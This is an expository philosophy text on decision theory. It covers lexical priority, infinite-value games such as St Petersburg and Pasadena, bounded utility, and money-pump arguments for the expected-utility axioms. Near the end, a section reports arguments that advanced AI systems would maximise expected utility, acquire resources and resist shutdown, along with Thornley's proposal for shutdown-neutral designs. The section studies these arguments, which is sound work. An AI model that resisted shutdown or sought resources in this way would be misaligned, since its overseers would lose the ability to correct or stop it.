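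The second person's headache then counts only half as much as the first person's, which is hard to justify. The numbers also fail under risk. If we weight them by probability, a 40% chance of a death scores −0.8, which is better than one certain headache. Setting the utility of a death at −2 million doesn't solve the problem, because a one in 10 million chance of a death would still score only −0.2.

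Someone who gives lives priority even under risk violates Continuity. She prefers a headache for sure to a gamble between no headache and a death, however small the chance of death. If that chance is zero, she prefers no headache, so no probability of death makes her indifferent between the headache and the gamble.

### Utilities as lists of numbers

We might try to represent her by giving a death a utility of minus infinity. Smith describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medications cure the disease, but each may cause a fatal reaction:

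| Medication | Chance of death | Expected utility if a death is infinitely bad | Expected utility as a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 5 | −∞ | (−1/5, 0) |
| Second | 1 in 100 | −∞ | (−1/100, 0) |
| Third | 1 in 10 million | −∞ | (−1/10,000,000, 0) |

The doctor should obviously choose the third medication, but infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so the theory permits all three.

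The last column avoids this by giving each outcome a list of utilities. A death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1). We average each position separately,

$$EU_i(A) = \sum_O P(O \mid A)\,u_i(O),$$

and compare the resulting lists in dictionary order. Melvin Hausner worked out the theory in 1954, and *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* contains a simpler derivation from his axioms. If we give up Continuity but keep von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms, we get lists of this kind. They are a little less definite than ordinary utilities, because we can add any multiple of the first number to the second. A death could equally well be (−1, −1000), since the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. Unlike Ines's two utility functions, which must agree before she has a preference, the numbers in a list leave no gaps, because the first always overrules the second.

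Other theorists keep one number for each outcome but use a larger number system, such as the hyperreal or surreal numbers, which includes infinitely large numbers that we can multiply and compare as usual. If a death has value −ω, where ω is infinitely large, the first two medications score −ω/5 and −ω/100, so the second is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such theories allow for versions of Continuity. For example, a headache would be exactly as bad as a 1/ω chance of dying. The mathematics is neater, but the agent still prefers any number of headaches to any ordinary probability of a death.

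### The slightest risk decides everything

Suppose a friend has a headache and you could drive to a pharmacy for painkillers, with a 1 in 10 million chance that the trip kills someone. Driving scores (−1/10,000,000, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1), so you must stay at home, even if a million people had headaches. Nearly everything we do slightly changes someone's chance of dying, so the first numbers are hardly ever equal and headaches would hardly ever affect a decision.

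Many people say they would never risk death for $10, however small the chance, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Defenders of Continuity use such cases to argue that nobody really has lexical preferences.

Following a 2018 proposal by Chad Lee-Stronach, Smith combines lists with permission to ignore very small risks. For each act, we delete the outcomes with probabilities below a threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and then calculate the lists. With a threshold of 1 in 5 million, we can ignore the fatal accident, so driving scores (0, 0) and you may go.

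But the verdict now depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose you could give your friend a pill drawn at random from a pile of 10 million, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers:

| Outcomes of giving a pill | What we ignore | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Poison" and "painkiller" | nothing | forbidden |
| One outcome for each poisoned pill, and "painkiller" | all the poisoned pills | permitted |
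| One outcome for each pill | everything | none |

We could treat outcomes as the same whenever they have the same utility, which gives the sensible verdict in the first row. But suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on up to ten. These outcomes have different utilities, so we would have to count them separately, and each would be improbable enough to ignore. Giving a pill would become permissible because more lives were at stake. Lee-Stronach compares each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome, so at least one outcome always remains, but we can still change the verdict by dividing the outcomes further.

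Smith proposes a different measure of risk for deciding what we may ignore. His normic account treats an outcome as riskier the less explanation it would need if it happened. A fatal accident on a short trip by a sober driver in a well-maintained car would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, but drawing a poisoned pill at random would not. He grades outcomes from 0 (the most normal) upwards, and gives "*X* or *Y*" the lower of the two grades. When we divide an outcome, at least one part therefore has the same grade as the whole, so we can never end up ignoring everything. He also proves that the verdicts eventually stop changing as we describe the outcomes more finely.

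This avoids the collapse, but not the original objection. Suppose only one pill in a billion is poisoned. Drawing the poisoned pill would still need no explanation, so you are not allowed to ignore the risk, and you would have to let any number of people suffer headaches rather than run it. Yet you are allowed to take the drive, which is a hundred times more dangerous.

Smith admits that a *probable* outcome can also count as negligible, which he finds troubling. Suppose a planner decides whether to allow 10 million trips to the pharmacy, each of which would cure one headache. The chance of at least one fatal accident is about 63%. But under Smith's rule for "or", "the first trip is fatal, or the second is, or the third is" and so on has the same grade as the most normal of these accidents, which is high enough to ignore. The planner may therefore allow the trips, although on average one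 person dies for every 10 million headaches cured, an exchange that lexical priority was supposed to forbid. Smith suggests a stricter threshold when more is at stake. But if the threshold were strict enough to count the accidents, the planner would have to prohibit trips that each driver is individually permitted to take.

### Games with no finite value

Ordinary prizes can cause similar trouble if there is no limit to how good they can be. In the St Petersburg game, which goes back to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. Her average winnings are

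$$\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac14 \times 4 + \tfrac18 \times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots,$$

which is infinite. She should apparently give everything she owns to play, although she has a 75% chance of winning no more than $4.

Gabriel Cramer answered in 1728 that extra money matters less the more one has. If the utility of a sum is its square root, the game is worth only about $5.83. Buchak's rule also gives a finite value. For Bob, who values every dollar equally and has *r*(*p*) = *p*², the game is worth 2 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $3. But if the player instead wins 4ⁿ dollars, the game has infinite value both for Bob and for someone with Cramer's square-root utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Buchak accepts this and concludes that some probabilities are too small to matter. Weirich argued that aversion to risk puts a finite limit on what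 a rational person would pay. An earlier version of that entry objects that some people enjoy risk.

From here on, the prizes are units of utility, so the player values each one in full. If she judges the game by its average payoff, she prefers it to every prize she could win, and will be disappointed whatever happens. Richard Jeffrey dismissed the problem on the grounds that anyone who offers the game is lying about having an unlimited bank. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that this doesn't help unless she is certain the offer is a lie. If she thinks there is one chance in a billion that it is honest, accepting it still has infinite expected utility. The slightest chance of playing the game therefore outweighs any ordinary prize, just as the slightest chance of a death outweighed any number of headaches.

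Infinite averages also fail to distinguish games that are plainly not equally good. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game pays one unit more than St Petersburg however the coin lands, but both averages are infinite. With the Pasadena game, Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, describe a harder case. It pays 2ⁿ/*n* if the first heads comes on an odd toss and costs the player 2ⁿ/*n* if it comes on an even one. The Altadena game pays one unit more in every case:

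| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| St Petersburg | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Petrograd | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | … |
| Pasadena | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | … |
| Altadena | 3 | −1 | 11/3 | −3 | … |

If we multiply the Pasadena payoffs by their probabilities and add them in order, we get 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. But if we take two losses after each gain, the same terms add up to half as much. We can reach any total by reordering the terms, because the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. To reach 100, we add gains until we pass 100, then losses until we fall below it, then gains again, and so on.

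Nover and Hájek imagine that someone writes each payoff of the Pasadena game on a card and then drops the cards. Picking them up in a different order doesn't change the game, so no order of addition seems to be the right one. The Pasadena game has no expected utility, and neither does the Altadena game, although Altadena is better in every state. Hájek and Nover report in *Complex Expectations* (2008) that Terrence Fine showed the standard axioms allow *any* finite values for St Petersburg, Pasadena and Altadena, even values that rank Pasadena first. So a person's probabilities and her utilities for every prize don't settle how she ranks the games. Colyvan concluded that whether to play Pasadena is an ill-posed question. *Perplexing expectations* (2006) replies that the fault lies with the current axioms, which leave the value open.

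The problem may arise in real choices as well as imaginary games. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that, on the probabilities our evidence plausibly supports, the value of humanity's future has no average, as in the Pasadena game. If so, no real option would be better than any other when judged by the expected total of everyone's welfare.

### Bounded utility

The simplest remedy is to put an upper and a lower limit on utility, as Kenneth Arrow recommended. Nobody can then construct these games, because the utility of the prizes would have to grow beyond the limit. This is also the only remedy considered here that keeps one real-valued utility function and all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Their theorem, as we proved it, doesn't require a limit, because it covers only lotteries over a finite list of outcomes. But the axioms do require one if we apply them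 to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. Without a limit, we could construct a game like St Petersburg, and any chance of playing it would be better than any sure prize, which violates Continuity.

The drawback of bounded utility is extreme caution near the limit. Suppose *t* years of good life have a utility of 1 − 2^(−*t*/100), so that each further century adds half as much as the one before. A thousand years are then worth 0.99902, while a 99.9% chance of a billion years, with immediate death otherwise, is worth at most 0.999. Someone with this utility function would therefore refuse a 0.1% risk of losing her thousand years, even for a life a million times as long. A higher limit or a slower curve would only make this happen at longer lives.

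Someone might accept that verdict for herself, but it is harder to accept if the years belong to different people, because the last person's welfare would count for almost nothing, like the later headaches in Smith's example. Nover and Hájek reject the restriction to bounded utility.

### Comparing games state by state

We can explain why Altadena is better without giving either game a value. In *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008), Colyvan compares two acts *f* and *g* by the difference in each state:

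$$D(f,g) = \sum_s P(s)\,\big[u(f(s)) - u(g(s))\big].$$

The first act is better if the total is positive. Altadena pays 1 more than Pasadena in every state, so the total is 1, whatever order we add the terms in. The same is true of Petrograd and St Petersburg. The method also works when neither game pays more in every state. If Petrograd paid 1 less than St Petersburg when the first heads came on the hundredth toss, the total would be 1 − 2 × (½)¹⁰⁰, which is still positive.

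The method is less helpful when she has to decide whether to play Pasadena at all. The difference between playing and getting nothing is the payoff itself, so the total again depends on the order of the cards. Kenny Easwaran proposes to value Pasadena at 0.69 because, if we fix a large enough number of plays in advance, the average payoff will almost certainly be close to that figure, however we arrange the cards. But Paul Bartha has constructed a similar game whose average payoff doesn't approach a fixed value even in this sense.

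Colyvan's rule also fails when St Petersburg itself is a prize. Suppose one game gives the player a free round of St Petersburg if the first heads comes on the second toss, and another does so if it comes on the third. The first game is clearly better, because its bonus is twice as likely. But the difference between the games is infinitely positive in one case and infinitely negative in the other, so the differences have no definite sum. A related problem arises if Petrograd and St Petersburg use separate coins, because Petrograd then no longer pays exactly one unit more in every state. Christopher Meacham avoids this second problem by arranging each game's results from worst to best before comparing them. These theories can rank many games that expected utility can't, but they compare games in pairs, and some pairs remain unranked.

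### Ignoring very small probabilities

The Comte de Buffon proposed in 1777 to ignore any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance of dying within the next day, although mortality tables put the odds against it at only 10,189 to 1. Under this rule, only the first 13 results of the St Petersburg game count, and each contributes one unit, so the game is worth about 13. Pasadena is worth about 0.73 and Altadena about 1.73. As the threshold falls, Pasadena's value approaches 0.69, because we drop results in order of probability, not in the order of the cards.

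Men of 56 ignore such a risk, but that doesn't show that they should. We also can't use one threshold for every choice. A shuffled deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, each far less probable than anything Buffon worried about, but one of them has to come up. Nicholas J. J. Smith (not the Smith who discusses the pills) therefore lets the threshold vary between lotteries. He argues that rationality can't demand infinite precision, so for every lottery there must be some probability small enough to ignore.

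His argument shows at most that we *may* ignore it. Someone who chooses to be precise could still give away a fortune to play the St Petersburg game without violating his principle. Yoaav Isaacs adds that the principle, combined with another that Nicholas Smith accepts, sometimes leads an agent to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

Ignoring small probabilities also conflicts with dominance. A follower of Buffon would be indifferent between a sure dollar and a ticket that pays a dollar plus a 1 in 20,000 chance of a million more. The ticket can't turn out worse, but she ignores the only result in which it turns out better. She could use the ignored results to break ties, but then she would need two numbers for each option, compared in dictionary order, and would have given up Continuity after all.

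## Can an agent without a single utility function be led into a sure loss?

Someone who breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can often accept the result in any single choice. Ines picks a career without preferring it, and Bob takes his $50 and skips the coin toss. It would be harder for them to accept that they will pay for something they could have kept for free. Money-pump arguments try to prove this. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives one for every axiom except Continuity, for which it gives something close. Gustafsson requires that the agent know in advance every offer she will receive, because losing money to someone who knows more isn't a sign of irrationality.

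### Preferences that go in a circle

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example of such a loss in 1955. A new recruit holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it brings more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges her $20 for each swap. After three swaps she has her original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

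This scheme fails if she knows about all three offers. She can use backward induction, which means working out what she would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there. She would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would lead back to the full professorship at a total cost of $60. She prefers to remain an assistant professor, so she stops after the first swap, having paid $20 for a contract she likes better than the one she had.

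A cleverer dean asks for the money first:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to receive no more offers | full professorship, $20 poorer | offer 2 |
| 2. Become an associate professor | associate professorship | offer 3 |
| 3. Become an assistant professor | assistant professorship | full professorship |

She would accept offer 3, so refusing offer 2 would make her an assistant professor. She prefers to be an associate professor, so she would accept offer 2. Refusing offer 1 would therefore make her an associate professor, and she prefers the full professorship even if it costs her $20. So she pays, although she could have kept the same contract for nothing by refusing three times.

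Philosophers already knew of a money pump that works against agents with foresight. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that the usual reasoning implausibly assumes the agent would still trust her own rationality after choosing irrationally. The dean's new scheme doesn't need that assumption. Suppose the agent could reach offer 3 without making a mistake. She would still be rational, so she would accept offer 3. But then refusing offer 2 was a mistake, because she prefers what offer 2 would have given her. So she can't reach offer 3 without a mistake, and similar reasoning shows that refusing offer 1 is a mistake too.

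So, given her preferences, she is right to pay. Gustafsson blames the preferences, because they stop her from carrying out the plan of refusing everything. His argument also assumes three things. First, she prefers the full professorship by some margin, so that a small enough fee doesn't change her mind. Second, what she should choose depends only on what she can still get, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Third, preferences are irrational if they would force such a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely she is to meet such a dean.

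Whether Maurice can be pumped through his cycle of home, Rome and mountaineering depends on which trades are possible. If staying at home after turning down Rome is a separate outcome, nobody can offer it to him as an alternative to mountaineering, so nobody can build the pump. Gustafsson answers that Maurice may reasonably care about looking like a coward, but not about which trip he turned down, so we should describe the outcome as staying at home without looking like a coward. Someone could offer him that instead of mountaineering. If he would still go mountaineering, his preferences are cyclic and the pump works, but if he would stay at home, his preferences are not cyclic.

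### Losing a pay rise between two careers

Ines has no preference between the army and the priesthood, and would still have none if the army paid slightly more. Suppose she has an offer of the better-paid army career. Someone lets her exchange it for the priesthood, and then the priesthood for the ordinary army career. Since she has no preference in either choice, she may accept both times and lose the extra pay for nothing. But she may also refuse, so nothing forces the loss on her.

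To get a pump that does force it, Gustafsson first argues that Ines should refuse the priesthood here. If she makes both exchanges, one of them was a mistake. It can't have been the second, because by then she could no longer get the pay rise, and she didn't prefer the priesthood to what she took. So it was the first. Whether a choice is a mistake can't depend on what she does later, so the first exchange is a mistake even if she then remains a priest. More generally, she should avoid any path that might leave her with something worse than what she can have now and can't lead to anything she prefers to it.

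This caution makes her exploitable. Suppose she holds an army offer and expects the following, where sums of $100 or $200 are too small to settle her choice of career:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | army, $100 poorer | offer 2 |
| 2 | army, $200 poorer | offer 3 |
| 3 | priesthood | offer 4 |
| 4 | priesthood, $100 poorer | army, nothing paid |

At offer 4 she might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her a priest who is $100 poorer, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the priesthood, so out of caution she would accept offer 3. This means that at offer 2 she would be choosing between the army at a cost of $200 and the priesthood, and she might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her in the army at a cost of $200, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the army at a cost of $100. So she accepts offer 1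 and pays $100, although she could have had the army for free by refusing all four offers.

This argument needs more assumptions than the one against cycles. It assumes that a sequence of choices can't be irrational if none of the choices is irrational and neither are the agent's beliefs and preferences. It also assumes that gaps in preference are symmetrical, so if a small loss on the army side doesn't settle the matter, some small loss on the priesthood side doesn't either. The weakest assumption is the requirement of caution, since Ines pays out of fear of choices that are entirely up to her.

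The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that she can avoid a sure loss by never choosing an option she prefers less than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, if she gives up the better-paid army career for the priesthood, she won't then take the ordinary army career. In the scheme with four offers, once she has refused to pay $100 to stay in the army, she won't pay $200. If she refuses the priesthood at offer 3, she won't pay for it at offer 4. She ends up in the army or the priesthood and pays nothing.

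Thornley also proves that the policy never makes her act against a preference. If it did, she would face two options, one that the policy forbids because she has turned down something better, and another that she likes even less. Both would be worse than what she turned down. But she would have foreseen this choice, so she wouldn't have turned down the better option. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive and that she can foresee the offers and her own choices.

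Gustafsson replies that this policy is a form of resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to a plan because she adopted it, and that it violates Decision-Tree Separability. When Ines chooses between the priesthood and the ordinary army career, the pay rise is gone whatever she does, so it gives her no reason to rule out the army. He adds that complete preferences would protect her just as well, so the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the policy.

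Both points may be correct, but they don't save the argument for Completeness. Ines has to take one career or the other and prefers neither, so she needs no special reason to choose by a policy instead of a coin toss. If she knows she always follows the policy, she can safely refuse offer 1. Gustafsson holds that she should be cautious even if she is certain what she would choose later, but this is hard to believe.

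### Do any theorems show that other agents must lose?

The dispute about Completeness affects predictions about advanced AI. Harris's *Summary* describes a paper in which Adam Bales concludes that one argument for such predictions fails. The argument makes three claims: advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility. Steve Omohundro argued along these lines in 2008. People who accept the argument often add that such systems would tend to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

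Thornley attacks the second claim. Writers on AI safety often support it by citing "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect she cares about and better in none. He went through the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them shows this:

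| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's, Savage's and Bolker's | Preferences that obey certain axioms have a certain kind of representation. | any link between breaking the axioms and losing |
| Dutch book theorems | Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led to accept bets that lose whatever happens. | any restriction on preferences |
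| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities. | any restriction on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities. | agents whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive |

The complete class theorem comes closest. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two situations she is in. Policy P scores 6 in the first and 2 in the second, Q scores 2 and 6, and R scores 3 in both. R is dominated, because tossing a coin between P and Q averages 4 in either situation. R also never maximises expected utility, because P or Q averages at least 4 however probable each situation is. By the theorem, an agent who avoids dominated policies behaves as if she had probabilities and maximised an expectation. But the theorem assumes that each result has a single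 score, and Ines has no single score for the army or the priesthood, so it doesn't apply to her.

One critic answers that money pumps and the complete class theorem would together give us a coherence theorem after all. An exploiter can charge an agent with cyclic preferences for trading round the cycle, and if she can't compare two goods, he can swap them in whichever direction suits him. Thornley replies that the pump rules out only cycles, and that Transitivity can fail without one. For example, someone might prefer *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z* but have a preferential gap between *X* and *Z*. And an agent who follows Thornley's policy will refuse the swaps that would leave her worse off.

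Another critic accepts most of this but denies that anyone made a serious error, since nobody lists every assumption when they put a theorem into plain English. The critic says we need an argument that an AI system will have goals in the first place, and that no theorem about consistency provides one. Thornley agrees with that last point.

A more troublesome objection is that real agents don't know which offers will come. Suppose Ines holds the ordinary army offer and refuses to exchange it for the priesthood, not knowing that she could then have exchanged the priesthood for the better-paid army career. She could avoid such losses by deciding in advance always to accept the priesthood, but that would in effect give her a preference for it. Thornley answers that if she has probabilities for later offers, she can treat the exchange as a lottery and avoid anything she expects to be dominated.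 Deciding in advance also doesn't always help. If joining the army is just as likely to lead to a better-paid priesthood, her chance of missing a pay rise is one half whichever career she commits to.

But if one sequence of offers is more likely than the other, committing in advance does reduce that chance. The policy also makes her act more and more like someone with complete preferences, because every option she turns down restricts what she may choose later. Thornley admits that an agent with gaps has no clear reason to preserve them. This is a problem for him, because he hopes to use such gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. So money pumps give little reason to think that an advanced AI system must maximise expected utility, but its designers, or the system itself, may still find it useful to fill the gaps.

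Gustafsson relies on Completeness in his arguments for Transitivity, Continuity, and the version of Independence that the representation theorem needs. If Ines can escape the money pump, all three arguments lose a premise. His pump against cyclic preferences is unaffected, and so is one against people like Bob, whose preferences have no gaps.

### Bob and the two coins

Bob, whose risk function is *p*², values a coin toss for $100 at $25, so he prefers a sure $26. But if an earlier coin toss will give him $200 on tails and this choice on heads, he prefers, before that first toss, planning to gamble on the second toss, which he values at $81.25, to planning to take the $26, which he values at $69.50.

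In the 1980s the economist Peter Hammond argued that difficulties of this kind show why we should obey Independence. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, trace such arguments to two assumptions. Consequentialism here means that a choice depends only on what can still happen. Reduction means that an agent ranks plans as she would rank single acts with the same results in every state. Bob prefers the plan of tossing, by Reduction, but he takes the $26 if the first coin lands heads, by Consequentialism, just as he would if someone offered him this choice on its own. So he won't carry out the plan he prefers. An agent who satisfies both assumptions and always carries out her plans can't have preferences like these.

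What happens to Bob depends on how he deals with the conflict:

| Way of choosing | What he does | Value to him in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: follow the plan that looks best now, without asking whether you will keep to it | plans to toss, but takes the $26 on heads | 69.50 |
| Sophisticated: predict your later choices and treat them as fixed | expects to take the $26, and would pay up to $11.75 to prevent it | at least 69.50 |
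| Resolute: adopt the best plan and stick to it | tosses on heads, though he would then rather have the $26 | 81.25 |

If he is naive, we can take his money. We give him a ticket that pays $26 on heads and $200 on tails, and charge him $5 to replace the $26 with the toss. If the first coin lands heads, we charge him another 50 cents to swap the toss back for the $26. He ends up with the prize his original ticket would have paid, less $5.50 on heads or $5 on tails.

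Gustafsson has a pump that works if Bob is sophisticated. Bob starts with a ticket that gives him the toss on heads and $200 on tails:

| Stage | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first coin: pay $10 to receive no more offers | the same ticket, $10 poorer | the first coin decides |
| After tails | no offer | $200 |
| After heads: exchange the toss for $26 | $26 | the toss for $100 |

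Bob knows he would take the $26, so refusing to pay leaves him with a plan worth 69.50. Keeping the ticket and paying $10 is worth 71.25, so he pays. If he had refused both offers, he would have had the same ticket and been $10 better off however the coins landed.

This pump requires much less than the one against Ines. It assumes foresight, Decision-Tree Separability and a preference with some margin, but no special rule of caution. But it works only against outright reversals, in which someone prefers *X* to *Y* but prefers the mixture containing *Y* to the one containing *X*. To establish the full axiom, Gustafsson must also exclude people who prefer *X* to *Y* but are indifferent between the mixtures. He makes *X* slightly worse, but still preferred to *Y*. These people now prefer the mixture containing *Y*, which is a reversal. This step needs Transitivity and the principle that making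 one prize worse makes a lottery worse. If people instead have a preferential gap between the mixtures, only Completeness excludes them.

Allais's choices need a slightly different pump, because a person can make them without ever comparing the parts of his lotteries. Suppose a woman prefers the sure million (A) to the gamble that usually pays a million (B), and the 10% chance of $5 million (D) to the 11% chance of $1 million (C). We give her a ticket that yields C if a fair coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. After the coin lands, we offer to exchange C for D, or B for A, for $200. She accepts either way. But look at her chances before the coin lands:

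| Ticket | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| C on heads, B on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| D on heads, A on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The exchanges leave her chances unchanged and cost her $200. If she foresees this, she will pay us $100 at the start to make no offers, although she could have kept her ticket for free. The same trick works with Ellsberg's urn. Whatever the urn contains, a ticket for "red or yellow" on heads and "black" on tails has an even chance of winning, and so does a ticket for "black or yellow" on heads and "red" on tails. Neither version relies on Completeness.

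Gustafsson's argument for Continuity is not a true money pump. Someone who violates Continuity by putting lives before everything else will pay a fixed sum, say $10, to remove even a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. The seller will almost certainly have taken her money for nothing. But she does get the risk removed, and Gustafsson concedes that paying for this may be less clearly irrational than paying for what one could have kept for free.

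### Turning down free information

Bob pays $10 to avoid having to choose after he learns how the first coin landed. Ahmed objects to Buchak's theory because it leads people to pay to avoid information in this way. Free information can't make a decision worse on average for someone who maximises expected utility, since she can always ignore it.

Rachael Briggs raises a similar objection using Allais's lotteries. In the version with a hundred tickets, an agent with Bob's risk function prefers A to B. Suppose that before she chooses, we offer her $100 to learn whether the ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, A's sure million is still worth 1 to her, but B is now a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she would choose B. If it is not, A and B both pay a million. Accepting the offer therefore gives her, in effect, B plus $100. She prefers A without the $100,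 so a sophisticated agent refuses the offer. Yet she could have accepted it and still chosen A, which would have left her $100 better off in every case.

Buchak replies that this better course was never open to a sophisticated agent. Sophisticated choice makes sense if we see a person as a series of selves, each of which decides for itself and can influence later selves only indirectly. No single self can choose both to listen and to take A. Buchak compares the earlier and later selves to two people, one who decides whether to accept the information and another who then chooses the lottery. Each does the best she can given what the other will do, although both would prefer a different pair of choices. Most game theorists call this unfortunate but not irrational. If we see a person as one agent who acts over time, that person should choose resolutely, and so listens, takes the $100 and chooses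 A.

Buchak thinks that people who accept her theory should not combine sophisticated choice with the view that rationality forbids dominated sequences of choices. She admits that having to give up this combination counts against her theory. She agrees with Briggs that naive choosers are irrational, and she suggests that resolute choice may be better if the selves of one person have a unity that separate people lack.

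Briggs's example also calls for caution because the agent forgoes a sure gain but doesn't pay for something she could have kept. Gustafsson argues that forgoing a sure gain can't always be irrational, because some endless series of offers make it unavoidable. Suppose someone keeps offering you one more dollar. You may stop at any time and keep what you have, but if you never stop, you have to give it all back and pay a penalty. Wherever you stop, you could have had another dollar. Bob's $10 is a clearer loss, but Buchak can give the same answer there, since no single self of a sophisticated Bob can choose to refuse both offers.

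Gustafsson also rejects resolute choice. Suppose the first coin has landed heads and Bob sticks to his plan of tossing. If he still prefers the $26, he is acting against his preference, and the chance of $200 that made the plan attractive is gone. If adopting the plan changed his preferences, he escaped the pump only by giving up the preferences that exposed him to it. And if he wants to stick to the plan for its own sake, he cares about something that no longer matters, like someone who sits through a bad film because he has paid for the ticket.

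This objection is much stronger against Bob than against Ines, whose policy never requires her to choose what she likes less. A defender of Bob has to argue either that the chance of $200 still matters after he has lost it, or that a good reason for adopting a plan can also be a reason to carry it out later.

### When a past chance still matters

Bradley and Stefánsson describe cases in which a past chance clearly does matter. In their example, adapted here to the hospital with one kidney, a doctor can give the kidney to Tom immediately or toss a coin between Ruth and Samir. The toss takes time, which makes the kidney slightly less useful to whoever gets it. The doctor still prefers the toss because she wants to spread the chances. The coin lands heads, so the kidney should go to Ruth. But Tom would benefit a little more, and the doctor can no longer use this toss to give anyone a fair chance.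 If she now looks only at results, she will give the kidney to Tom, and a sophisticated doctor who foresees this won't toss the coin.

Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, since people use coins to be fair all the time. On their view, the toss benefits both Ruth and Samir, even the one who loses, by giving each a real chance. If the doctor then gave the kidney to Tom, she would take that benefit away from both. So she still has a reason after the toss to do what she planned, and she can foresee that she will act on it. Unlike a resolute Bob, she doesn't have to choose against her preferences. Whether she violates Consequentialism depends on whether we count the chances she gave people as part of the outcome.

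Their account also explains why she shouldn't toss the coin again, even though tossing it seemed best a moment earlier. If she tossed again after heads, Samir's overall chance would be ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾ and Ruth's would be ¼.

The doctor would also be right to refuse some free information. If someone offered to tell her how the coin had landed before she had decided which patient gets the kidney on heads, she should decline, because once she knew, she could no longer use the coin to choose fairly. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that if it is reasonable to value chances in this way, it can also be reasonable to avoid information, and critics can't simply treat doing so as proof of irrationality.

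Ellsberg's urn calls for a different defence. Before the draw, a bet on red has a known chance of one third. Suppose we learn that the ball is not yellow and may then choose between red and black:

| Bet | Chance before the news | Chance after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 | between 0 and 2/3 |

Red no longer has a known chance, so someone who chose it for that reason may reasonably change her mind. Ruth's and Samir's chances were something of value that survived from their earlier plans, but nothing of value survives from hers, so Bradley and Stefánsson don't recommend that she stick to it. They reject Reduction instead. A bet that she places without further news differs from a plan under which she will learn something before betting, even if both pay the same in every state. If she pays to bet before the news arrives, she is buying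 a known chance, which she wants.

Bob can't use either defence, because he doesn't value chances for their own sake. He must be willing to toss the coin when he would rather have the $26, or accept that he will sometimes pay to keep a ticket.
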